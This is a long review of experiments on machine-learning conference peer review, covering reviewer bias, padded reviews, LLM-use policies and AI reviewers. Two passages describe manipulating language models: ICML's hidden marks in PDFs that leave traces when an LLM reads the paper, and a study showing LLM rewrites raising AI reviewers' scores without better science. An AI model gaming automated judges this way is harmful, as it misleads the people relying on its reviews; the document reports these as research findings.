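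The trial could not show whether that would change a decision, because it involved no actual decisions. Stelmakh and colleagues note that at ICML 2012, papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as those with 2.33, a difference that one of three reviewers could make by changing a score by one point. But papers with higher scores are also better on average, so lowering one score by a point would probably reduce a paper's chances by less than a factor of six.

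An easy remedy is to hide a paper's history from reviewers until they have submitted their first reviews. The trial tested hiding the history, since some reviewers saw no label, but it did not test revealing it later. Reviewers who then learn about a rejection might still lower their scores during the discussion. Some conferences have shown the history only to senior committee members. ICLR's public archive of rejected papers makes the history harder to keep private, since a reviewer at another conference can look a paper up there.

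### Citing the reviewer's own work

Authors sometimes hear advice to cite potential reviewers. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) examined whether this helps in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, using first-round scores from ICML 2020 and the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC). They estimate that citing a reviewer raised that reviewer's score by 0.23 points on EC's 5-point scale and by up to 0.42 points on ICML's 6-point scale. One extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so the EC effect corresponds to a rise of about 2.5%.

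This is weaker evidence than a trial because authors chose whom to cite, so papers that cite their reviewer may differ from other papers in ways that also affect the score. For example, cited reviewers may know the subject better, be more senior, or have asked for the paper when bidding. A reviewer may also have good reason to mark a paper down for leaving out her own closely related work. Stelmakh and colleagues designed their analysis to account for all of these and for the quality of the paper.

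But researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure. A reviewer who has spent years developing a method will probably think a paper that extends it is important. The paper will cite her, but she would think it important even without the citation. Her bid and stated expertise may capture only part of this sympathy. To settle the question, researchers could borrow the design of the resubmission trial and randomly give reviewers a version of a paper with or without a citation to their work.

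Conferences could avoid the bias by never assigning a paper to someone it cites, but they would lose many of their best-qualified reviewers, which seems worse than an effect this small and uncertain. In 2021, EC's organisers deliberately assigned more cited reviewers, partly to give the study enough data and partly because earlier research had found that citations help identify people who will review a paper well. As a result, 58% of EC submissions had at least one cited reviewer.

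### Who speaks first in the discussion

In experiments on group decisions, the rest of the group often follows the first proposal. If this herding also happens in peer review, whether a paper is accepted could depend on which reviewer the area chair asks to start the discussion.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested for herding on 1,544 ICML 2020 papers, chosen because reviewers disagreed and the decision looked close. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They wrote to both reviewers because asking only one might have changed who took part as well as who went first. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about the experiment.

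The requests worked well enough for a fair test. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. Yet ICML accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference of −4 percentage points (95% interval −8 to +1). Herding would have made the difference positive. Average scores changed by the same tiny amount in both groups.

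The interval around this null result leaves little room for even a small effect. At its upper end, asking the favourable reviewer to go first would raise a paper's chance of acceptance by one percentage point. The requests changed who opened the discussion for only about 44% of papers, so the effect of actually going first could be about two points. The trial is weaker evidence about reviewers who start a discussion unprompted. They may be more forceful, and some of the older experiments that found herding let participants choose who went first.

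The order of speaking made no difference, but discussion did change scores. Reviewers with extreme views moved towards the middle, so the standard deviation of a paper's scores fell from about 1.1 to 0.9 points in both groups, while the average did not change. Closer agreement does not necessarily mean that the reviewers had found the right answer. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of medical care reviews in which discussion increased agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between different pairs.

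Reviewers may also defer to other reviewers' scores without hearing an argument. *Prior and Prejudice* describes a trial in which medical school faculty reviewing grant applications saw randomly generated scores presented as those of other reviewers. Forty-seven per cent of the faculty changed their own scores, and all but one of these moved towards the invented ones. Grant reviewers are supposed to reach a consensus, so some may have been cooperating rather than changing their minds.

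Area chairs therefore have little reason to worry about who opens a discussion. But to see how much reviewers independently agree, they should look at the scores from before the discussion.

### Longer reviews get better ratings

Conferences give awards to good reviewers, and researchers often judge a change to peer review by asking people to rate the reviews it produces. Both practices assume that people can recognise a good review. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this at NeurIPS 2022 by padding ten real reviews. They repeated headings, copied the summary into other boxes and pasted in text from the paper's abstract, raising the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding anything useful. They asked 458 reviewers and area chairs who had not handled these papers to each rate one review, in either its original or its padded version.

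The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. When one person rated the padded version of a review and another rated the original, the padded version scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half (95% interval 60% to 69%, where 50% would mean no effect). Scores rose most for coverage of "all the required aspects", although the padding covered nothing new. Area chairs showed a similar bias, but the estimate for them is less precise because only 124 took part.

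In a separate, non-randomised comparison in the same study, authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews that recommended rejecting it. Goldberg and colleagues had matched the reviews for length and for quality as judged by outsiders, so better reviewing is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

The trial did not test whether ACs give long reviews more weight when they decide on papers. The participants also knew they were rating reviews for a study and had less at stake than an AC.

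The result weakens some of the evidence about novice reviewers. *Prior and Prejudice* compared the participants who went on to review for ICML 2020 with the conference's other reviewers. The participants wrote longer reviews and got slightly better ratings from area chairs. Stelmakh and colleagues took this as a sign, with caveats, that these recruits were at least as good as the usual reviewers, but the length of their reviews could partly explain the better ratings.

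If conferences reward reviewers according to these ratings, they will encourage padding, which reviewers can now produce with almost no effort using an LLM. Goldberg and colleagues suggest partly or fully automating the evaluation of reviews, but their trial did not test this. Conferences could also compare only reviews of similar length, but then a long review would get no credit for its length even when the length was justified.

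### The inserted flaw that one review in 79 found

Nobody knew how good the papers in any of these trials really were, so the researchers could show that something irrelevant had shifted a judgement but not which judgement was right. If researchers insert a flaw into a paper, they know that a reviewer who misses it has made a mistake. In one such experiment, described in a 2022 survey of research on peer review, only one of 79 reviews found the flaw. The survey is by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who co-authored several of these trials. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, cites the same survey for the broader point that expert reviewers can miss major errors and recommend acceptance.

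One in 79 is 1.3%, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 7% if the reviews were independent. If a paper had four such reviewers, the chance that at least one would notice the flaw is about 5%, or 25% at the top of that range. These figures apply only to that particular flaw. Accidental errors may be easier to spot, and some committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment did catch wrong proofs.

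The low rate is less surprising given how much work it can take to check a paper. An expert can often tell whether a result is interesting from the introduction and the main findings. To tell whether it is correct, she may have to work through each step of a proof or the details of an experiment, some of which may be in supplementary material that she doesn't have to read. Acceptance is therefore reasonable evidence that several researchers found a paper convincing and worth publishing, but weak evidence that anyone checked it line by line.

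The 79 reviews came from people doing the ordinary job of reviewing, which includes judging novelty, clarity and importance in a few hours. Someone with a week to check a single proof might do much better, so these reviews don't show that reviewers cannot find errors.

A conference could ask one reviewer to check a paper's central proof or experiment and say exactly which parts she had verified, while the other reviewers judged whether the result mattered. Organisers could test this by inserting flaws into a few papers, with the authors' consent, and comparing how often the checkers and the ordinary reviewers found them.

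In a medical journal study that Goldberg and colleagues describe, researchers sent out an invented manuscript with known flaws and asked editors to rate the reviews. Reviews that reported more of the flaws tended to get somewhat better ratings, so ratings depend on substance as well as length. A direct count of the flaws each reviewer found would be harder to inflate with padding.

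## Trials and measurements of language models in reviewing

Many reviewers now use LLMs, and conferences disagree about how much use to allow. In 2026 ICML tested a complete ban against a rule that allowed limited use. The choice of rule made almost no difference to scores or decisions, but many reviewers broke whichever rule they had, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of LLMs than it seems.

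### Two policies at ICML 2026

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs. For 2026, it set up two policies for its main track. The conservative policy kept the ban. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and related work, and to polish text they had written themselves. They could not ask it to judge the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of papers. Of the reviewers ICML asked in advance, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and half would accept either.

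Kim and colleagues built two experiments into this arrangement. In the first, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy, randomly switched 1,686 of them to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 unchanged.

| | Switched to conservative | Left permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
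| Mean review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues randomised reviewers who were willing to work under either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. 940 papers received at least one review from each group, which allowed comparisons between reviews of the same paper. The average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% interval −0.07 to +0.07), and reviews written under the permissive policy were about 200 characters longer.

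Area chairs gave slightly higher quality ratings to reviews of papers left under the permissive policy, but adjusting for length halved the gap. Those reviews were 7% longer, which may explain some of the gap, since padding alone raised the ratings of reviews at NeurIPS 2022. The second experiment found no difference in quality ratings.

### Why the trial tests policies and not LLMs

Kim and colleagues randomised the rule on LLM use, but reviewers still chose whether to use one. Some did so despite the ban, and some who were allowed to did not. Papers left under the permissive policy could also go to reviewers working under the conservative one. Based on the conference's totals, only about 60% of these papers' reviews came from people who were allowed to use an LLM.

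The researchers checked how much the policy changed behaviour by running a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified 59% of the reviews of switched papers as human-written, compared with 37% for papers left under the permissive policy. The policy therefore changed how roughly one review in five was written, so the trial would detect only about a fifth of any effect of LLM use.

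Given the sample sizes, the permissive policy could have had any effect on the acceptance rate from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. Kim and colleagues do not make this calculation, but dividing those limits by the 22-point gap in the share of human-written reviews gives a rough range for the effect of replacing all of a paper's human-written reviews with ones that involved an LLM. The paper's chance of acceptance could fall by up to 12 points or rise by up to 8. The same calculation for the average score gives a narrower range, from about −0.1 to +0.2 points out of 6. Both calculations assume that the policy affected outcomes only through the kind of LLM use that Pangram detects, and both ignore the uncertainty in the 22-point gap.

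The result also reflects only the reviewers who would use an LLM if allowed but not if forbidden. Someone who pastes a paper into a chatbot and submits the answer as a review would probably do so under either policy. The trial is therefore very weak evidence about such reviews, which are the ones authors complain about most, but it is good evidence that organisers can expect nearly the same decisions from either policy.

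### Three measures of rule-breaking

In July 2026, about two months after the review process ended, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of reviewers about their LLM use. The survey, Pangram and a check by the organisers give very different measures of how often people broke the conservative policy.

| Measure | Result under the conservative policy | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' check | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews flagged | Text copied from an LLM that had read the paper |
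| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of 732 reviewers admitted LLM use | Any use that the reviewer remembers and admits |
| Pangram | 52.2% of reviews classed as human-written, so 47.8% not | Wording that looks partly or wholly AI-generated |

The organisers hid a mark in each PDF that would leave a trace in a review copied from an LLM. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) accept in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this check may catch only the most careless use, and they put the chance of even one false alarm at 1 in 10,000. The 1.5% is therefore a minimum, and probably well below the true rate. The same check flagged only 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, although 91.5% of surveyed reviewers under that policy said they had used an LLM.

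The check and the survey differ partly because the check counted reviews and the survey counted people. The flagged reviews came from 506 reviewers, about 4.5% of everyone under the conservative policy. The survey excluded people the organisers had caught, and adding them back would raise its figure to at most 26%. Some reviewers presumably hid their use of language models even though the survey was anonymous. Only about 7% of reviewers responded, and winners of reviewing awards were over-represented, though correcting for the awards barely changed the result.

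Pangram's figure probably overstates rule-breaking. The conservative policy allowed spelling and grammar checkers, so a reviewer whose checker rewrote her sentences could submit AI-sounding text without breaking the rule. Detectors also make mistakes. Saha and colleagues, whose work Kim and colleagues summarise, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often labelled human-written reviews as LLM-written when an LLM had only polished them. Such polishing would still break a complete ban, but the permissive policy allowed it, so reviewers flagged under that policy may have broken no rule.

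Probably between a quarter and a half of reviewers broke the ban. A detector can help estimate such a share even if it is not accurate enough to justify accusing individual reviewers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, a conference with 50,000 such reviews would have 500 false accusations.

Reviewers under the permissive policy broke the rules too. In the survey, 36.5% of them reported at least one forbidden use, most often brainstorming feedback or questions (24%), drafting part of the review (16%) or identifying the paper's strengths and weaknesses (15%). The policy didn't mention another common use, checking technical correctness (41%). When reviewers explained inappropriate or doubtful uses, they often cited their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed.

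### The 497 desk rejections

ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their 398 reciprocal reviewers had broken the conservative policy by using an LLM. The first version of the announcement by Agarwal and colleagues linked these papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers, and some accounts may still repeat that number. That is the total number of reviewers detected, including 108 who were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. The organisers also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged.

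These reviewers had all agreed to work under the ban, either by choosing it or by saying that both policies were acceptable. But their co-authors also lost papers, and some other authors had to wait while area chairs replaced the deleted reviews.

The argmin blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* calls the operation absurd. It argues that conferences keep responding to a broken process by giving people more work, which they then hand to LLMs, and it predicts that reviewers will learn to remove the marks. The reasons reviewers gave in the survey support the point about workload. Still, the people caught had agreed to a clear rule, and ICML could hardly offer authors an LLM-free review if it ignored proof that they hadn't received one. It is not known whether the rejections will deter anyone next year.

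### How many reviews LLMs write

ICLR 2026 let reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram classified 15,899 of the conference's 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at several computer science conferences. A rate of growth can't be calculated from these figures because the first counts fully generated reviews and the second measures modified text.

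The 21% is also compatible with the much larger share at ICML, because the ICML figure includes reviews that mix human and AI text. Occasional false alarms would not change the 21% much. If Pangram wrongly flagged 2% of the other reviews, the true share would still be about 19%.

Polishing could matter more, because a detector could class a review as fully AI-generated even if the reviewer read the paper carefully, wrote her own criticisms in rough notes and used an LLM only to turn them into paragraphs. The 21% figure is therefore better evidence of how often LLMs worded the reviews than of how often they judged the papers.

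### Automated feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

An LLM can also comment on a review and leave the reviewer to decide what to change. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this at ICLR 2025 (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). They randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and kept 22,364 as a control group. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, checked the selected reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It could post suggestions about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and only the reviewer and the program chairs saw them.

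The system gave feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. Most of the others received none because the system rated them good enough already. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the system because it leaves out the selected reviews that received no feedback. If we count every selected review and assume that nobody revised one without feedback, the rate is 22.4%. The feedback therefore raised the revision rate by roughly 13 to 17 percentage points.

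It is less clear that the revisions improved the reviews. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89. But Thakkar and colleagues drew those pairs from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, and revised reviews were 80 words longer on average. Since readers tend to favor padded reviews, the added length may explain some of the preference.

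In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the submission already gave results for one Llama model, and the reviewer asked instead about a newer one with a particular dataset. The feedback spared the authors a question they had already answered, but it left them with a new experiment to consider.

Most of the system's suggestions were requests for reviewers to be more specific. Few were claims that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper, because the designers required the system to be certain and to quote the relevant passage before making such a claim. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether an LLM can correct factual mistakes in reviews, which matter more than vagueness.

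Authors' replies were 6% longer when their reviewer was in the feedback group, and the reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, though longer replies could also mean that reviewers had asked for more. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the results are also compatible with a real increase of up to about three percentage points.

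### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at AAAI-26, the 2026 annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The system wrote a clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. It finished them all in under a day, for less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

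Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group and the pilot cannot show how these reviews affected decisions. The main evidence is a voluntary survey of authors and committee members, who submitted 5,834 ratings of individual reviews on nine criteria. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of them. On a scale from −2 to 2, they scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points that people had not considered. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor problems, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance badly.

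Respondents knew which reviews were AI-generated. Many found those reviews too long, but the length may have made them look thorough. Human reviewers also gave verdicts on the papers, which the AI reviews did not, and authors tend to rate a review lower when it recommends rejection. This might help explain why authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, although both accepted and rejected authors found the AI reviews more thorough. Biswas and colleagues built the system they were evaluating, with free computing credits from OpenAI.

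The committee members' answers suggest that people and LLMs notice different problems. Of these respondents, 47% said that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said that it changed their view of the paper, which makes it a weak filter, though it may still help authors revise.

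Researchers are divided on whether other conferences should copy AAAI. In the ICML survey, 54% of respondents favoured some kind of pilot, many of them only if authors could opt in, and 30% opposed one. Baumann and colleagues cite another survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

### Finding errors before and during review

The best argument for using LLMs is that they may find errors that reviewers miss. Biswas and colleagues tested their system on 783 flaws, such as incorrect technical claims or inadequate evaluations, that an LLM had inserted into papers from the previous year's AAAI conference. The system identified 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to an LLM. It found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of the flaws in how a paper presented its significance.

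These rates are much higher than in the experiment where one human review in 79 identified an inserted flaw, but the papers and flaws were different. An LLM also both created the AAAI flaws and judged whether a review had found them, and LLMs may find flaws inserted by LLMs easier to spot than human mistakes. More importantly, the test counted hits but not false alarms, so a review that listed every conceivable weakness would score well. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates of up to 35% for current error-detection tools. At that rate, an AC would not save much time, because every alleged error would need checking.

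False alarms do less harm if authors get the report before they submit, since they know the paper and can dismiss a mistaken criticism. Google and ICML tried this in January 2026 with an AI tool that gave private feedback on about 4,500 papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reports 869 responses from authors. Of the respondents with theoretical papers, 35% said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had led them to run new experiments.

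The authors who replied may have been the most satisfied, and the tool's developers and the conference's chairs reported the results. Still, these answers are more persuasive than general praise, because an author close to a deadline is unlikely to spend an hour repairing a proof unless she believes it has a gap. Nobody checked the repairs independently, so the survey doesn't show how many gaps were real, or whether reviewers would have found them.

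According to Kim and colleagues, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has begun using an AI reviewer solely to assess whether submissions are sound. This seems more promising than a general AI review, because a human can check a specific claim about an equation or a table, and the complaints about AI judgements of novelty matter less.

### Uniform reviews and rewritten papers

Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not produce reviews. They set two minimum conditions for automated reviewing: it must preserve the variety of reviewers' views, and it must not let authors raise their scores without improving the science. They present evidence that current systems fail both.

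To test variety, they turned each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and measured how close the lists were. For 60 ICLR 2026 papers, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. AI reviews of different papers also resembled each other more than human reviews did. The stock phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in the ICLR reviews of even 1% of papers. Among the reviews that ICLR actually received, the difference was much smaller, with a similarity across papers of 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. This is probably partly because real reviewers use different models and prompts, and some edit the results.

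Similar wording does not prove that reviewers share an opinion, but the gap widened when the researchers looked only at weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries don't fully explain it. AI reviewers' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). If a conference repeated the NeurIPS duplication experiment with AI reviewers, the two committees might well agree more often than the human ones did, but they would also share blind spots.

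Baumann and colleagues reject the argument that human reviewers are too inconsistent to be worth defending, mainly because different people make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Systems trained on similar data may repeat the same mistake in every review, and adding more systems would not help.

They tested the second condition by giving an LLM each of the 60 papers and an AI review of it, then asking it to rewrite the paper. Nobody checked the result or ran new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. The rewrites added cautious words such as "typically" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Some also changed the content, mostly by adding interpretations that the results did not support.

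A clearer paper may deserve a somewhat higher score, and human reviewers might also have preferred the rewritten versions. Testing whether the weakness is specific to AI would require showing both versions to people. Even if human reviewers share it, the weakness would be easier to exploit at scale in a conference's official AI reviewer, because a way of rewriting that pleases it would work for every paper sent to it, while an author who learns to please one human reviewer gains little with the next.

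Baumann and colleagues also compared how well scores predicted decisions on 8,015 ICLR papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time. This gap may overstate the weakness of AI reviews, because decision-makers could see the scores and may have discounted reviews that read like a chatbot's. Most ICLR reviews were also not AI-generated, so the human average probably drew on more reviews per paper and contained less noise.

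### Comparisons with well-paid human reviewers

Outside machine learning, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. King and Worthington run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before journal submission, and they say they expected to find a good case for human reviewing. They compared 134 of its reviews with AI reviews of the same papers. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, Claude Opus wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5 ranked them above the human reviews in every pair. Three former journal editors each ranked pairs from a random set of ten and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

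The editors' verdict is stronger evidence than the second model's, since LLMs may favour text that resembles their own. But 87% would match 26 out of 30 judgements, and if all three editors read the same ten pairs, those judgements covered only ten papers. The editors also judged the quality of the reviews, which doesn't establish that the criticisms were correct. Earlier comparisons that King and Worthington cite had conflicting results. Human reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* contained more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, while editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

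King and Worthington share Baumann and colleagues' concern that AI reviews could push research towards conventional arguments, and warn that this could happen even if each review is better than the human one it replaces. Both groups could be right, since an author wants the most useful single review, while conference organisers want several reviews that do not all miss the same thing.

### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

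NeurIPS has designed a trial that could separate the effect of using an LLM from the effect of a rule about LLM use. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without an LLM, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. Reviewers use the LLM inside OpenReview, which records all prompts and responses. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how they were produced. The principal investigator is Joydeep Biswas, who also led the AAAI-26 study.

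The records will show how much participants used the conference's own LLM, but not whether anyone in the unassisted group used another chatbot. The ICML trial could only estimate LLM use from surveys and detectors. Both authors and reviewers had to volunteer, so participants may be more careful or more enthusiastic about LLMs than usual. If LLM help makes reviews longer, the area chairs' assessments could again reward length. As of early October 2026, there was no sign of results.

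## Later records: citations, errors and rejected papers

Years after a conference, researchers can compare a paper's review scores with what became of it. The scores predict citations only weakly. It is still unclear whether accepted papers contain fewer errors than rejected ones, but accepted papers do contain many errors, and conferences have few ways to correct them.

### NeurIPS 2014, seven years later

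In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citation counts for the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014, where they had run the first duplication experiment. They used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and converted each count to log₁₀(1 + citations) so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate the result. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and citations was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so the true correlation could easily be zero.

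Rejected papers were harder to track. Cortes and Lawrence searched for papers with similar titles by the same contact author, and found 680 of the 1,264. Other conferences and journals had published 427 of these, including 72 at AAAI and 33 at ICML. The remaining 253 were available only as preprints or loose PDFs. Among the 680 papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

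Among the rejected papers, scores predict citations only weakly. The correlation is 0.22, so scores account for about 5% of the variation in citations. Some of these papers have hundreds or thousands of citations, and the most cited has more than all but two of the accepted papers.

Reviewers in 2014 also answered yes or no to whether a paper might have a major impact. For accepted papers, these answers correlated with citations at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers both make reviewers confident and attract citations. The two committees' confidence in their reviews of the same paper had a correlation of 0.39, so confidence seems to depend partly on the paper.

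### How selection weakens a correlation

The difference between 0.05 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected ones is too large to be chance. But some difference would appear even if reviewers judged strong and weak papers equally well. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, so their scores vary little and are less able to predict anything, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

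A rough calculation, which Cortes and Lawrence do not make, shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the correlation across all submissions, and *u* the spread of scores within a group as a fraction of the spread across all submissions. The correlation within the group is then

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, *u* is about 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies 0.29 across all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed correlation among accepted papers is only 0.05, but given the uncertainty in both figures, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in thirteen.

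Restriction of range therefore explains much of the contrast. The evidence that reviewers were especially bad at ranking good papers is at most suggestive, though it fits the 2021 finding that committees agreed least about which papers deserved talks and spotlights.

Looking at all the papers together would avoid the restriction, but acceptance may itself bring citations, since NeurIPS published the accepted papers sooner and gave them an audience. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) reports a strong link between a conference's selectivity and its papers' citation counts, but offers several explanations. Selective conferences may pick better papers or make papers more visible, or authors who expect few citations may submit elsewhere.

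Researchers cannot use the duplicated papers to tell these explanations apart, because NeurIPS 2014 accepted every paper that either committee chose. They could instead compare papers just above and just below the acceptance threshold, which should be nearly equal in quality.

### Public scores at ICLR

ICLR also publishes the scores of rejected papers, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) compared ICLR 2020 scores with citations per day since each paper first appeared online. They used rank correlation, which compares the order of papers on each measure.

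| Papers | NeurIPS 2014 | ICLR 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.05 | 0.17 (posters only) |
| Rejected | 0.22 (those traced) | 0.22 (including withdrawn papers) |
| All | No figure given | 0.46 |

Tran and colleagues attribute most of the 0.46 to the exposure that accepted papers get at the conference. Restriction of range must explain some of the drop within each group. But if ICLR rejected about three quarters of submissions, the formula above gives a correlation of about 0.35 among the rejected papers, well above the 0.22 they found. The rest of the drop could come from exposure, or from area chairs recognising promising papers that the scores had missed.

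Among the 107 spotlights and 48 orals, the correlation was about zero. These groups are too small and too narrowly selected to show that reviewers cannot rank the best papers.

Tran and colleagues also report that the correlation across all submissions fell from 0.58 in 2017 to 0.47 in 2020 (slightly different from their 0.46). They count this as one sign that reviewing got worse. However, the 2017 papers had three more years to collect citations, and early counts are noisy.

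*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) corrects its own earlier finding that human review scores had a correlation of only 0.189 with citations. That figure was much too low because the original source of citation data had missed many recent citations. For 123 papers that also appeared in a second source, the original source listed 57% as uncited after a year, while the second listed 8%.

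*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports results broadly consistent with the follow-up of NeurIPS 2014. Rejected ICLR papers with higher scores tended to get more citations, but many rejected papers became highly cited. Reviewers were also more likely to have disagreed about highly cited papers. This gives some support to Cortes and Lawrence's argument that a conference should tolerate disagreement about unusual work.

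*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) replaces citation counts with a measure of how far a paper changed the direction of later research. It finds that ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 did not predict this. It also infers that repeated review does not select for disruptive work, because the median for 280 papers that ICLR rejected and later accepted was 0.758, almost the same as the 0.759 for papers it had never rejected. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 280 papers eventually passed, and a committee that was good at spotting disruptive work would also have accepted resubmissions that were as disruptive as the other accepted papers.

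The same study reports that 71% of rejected papers disappear from the scholarly record. Cortes and Lawrence could not trace 46% of the rejected papers in their sample. Authors often change a paper's title or merge it into another project, so some of the missing papers probably survive in another form. If the rest vanished, their later influence can't show whether the reviewers were right, because nobody had the chance to use them.

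Citations are an even worse measure of correctness, since researchers cite papers for being famous, useful as a baseline, or wrong. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that conferences should publish refutations, gives the example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The paper that introduced it has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

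### Mistakes in accepted papers

A more direct test is to look for errors in the papers themselves. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). They told it to report only objective mistakes, such as invalid proofs, wrong calculations, or text that contradicts a table. GPT-5 then rechecked its list to remove false alarms and marked the mistakes that might change a result or mislead a reader.

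It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers and an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, more than half of them mathematical. It found potentially substantive mistakes in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers.

Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the reported mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. These came from only 60 papers, in all of which GPT-5 had reported a substantive mistake, so precision could differ for the rest. To estimate how much the system missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. If both rates held for all papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60), a figure that is not in their paper.

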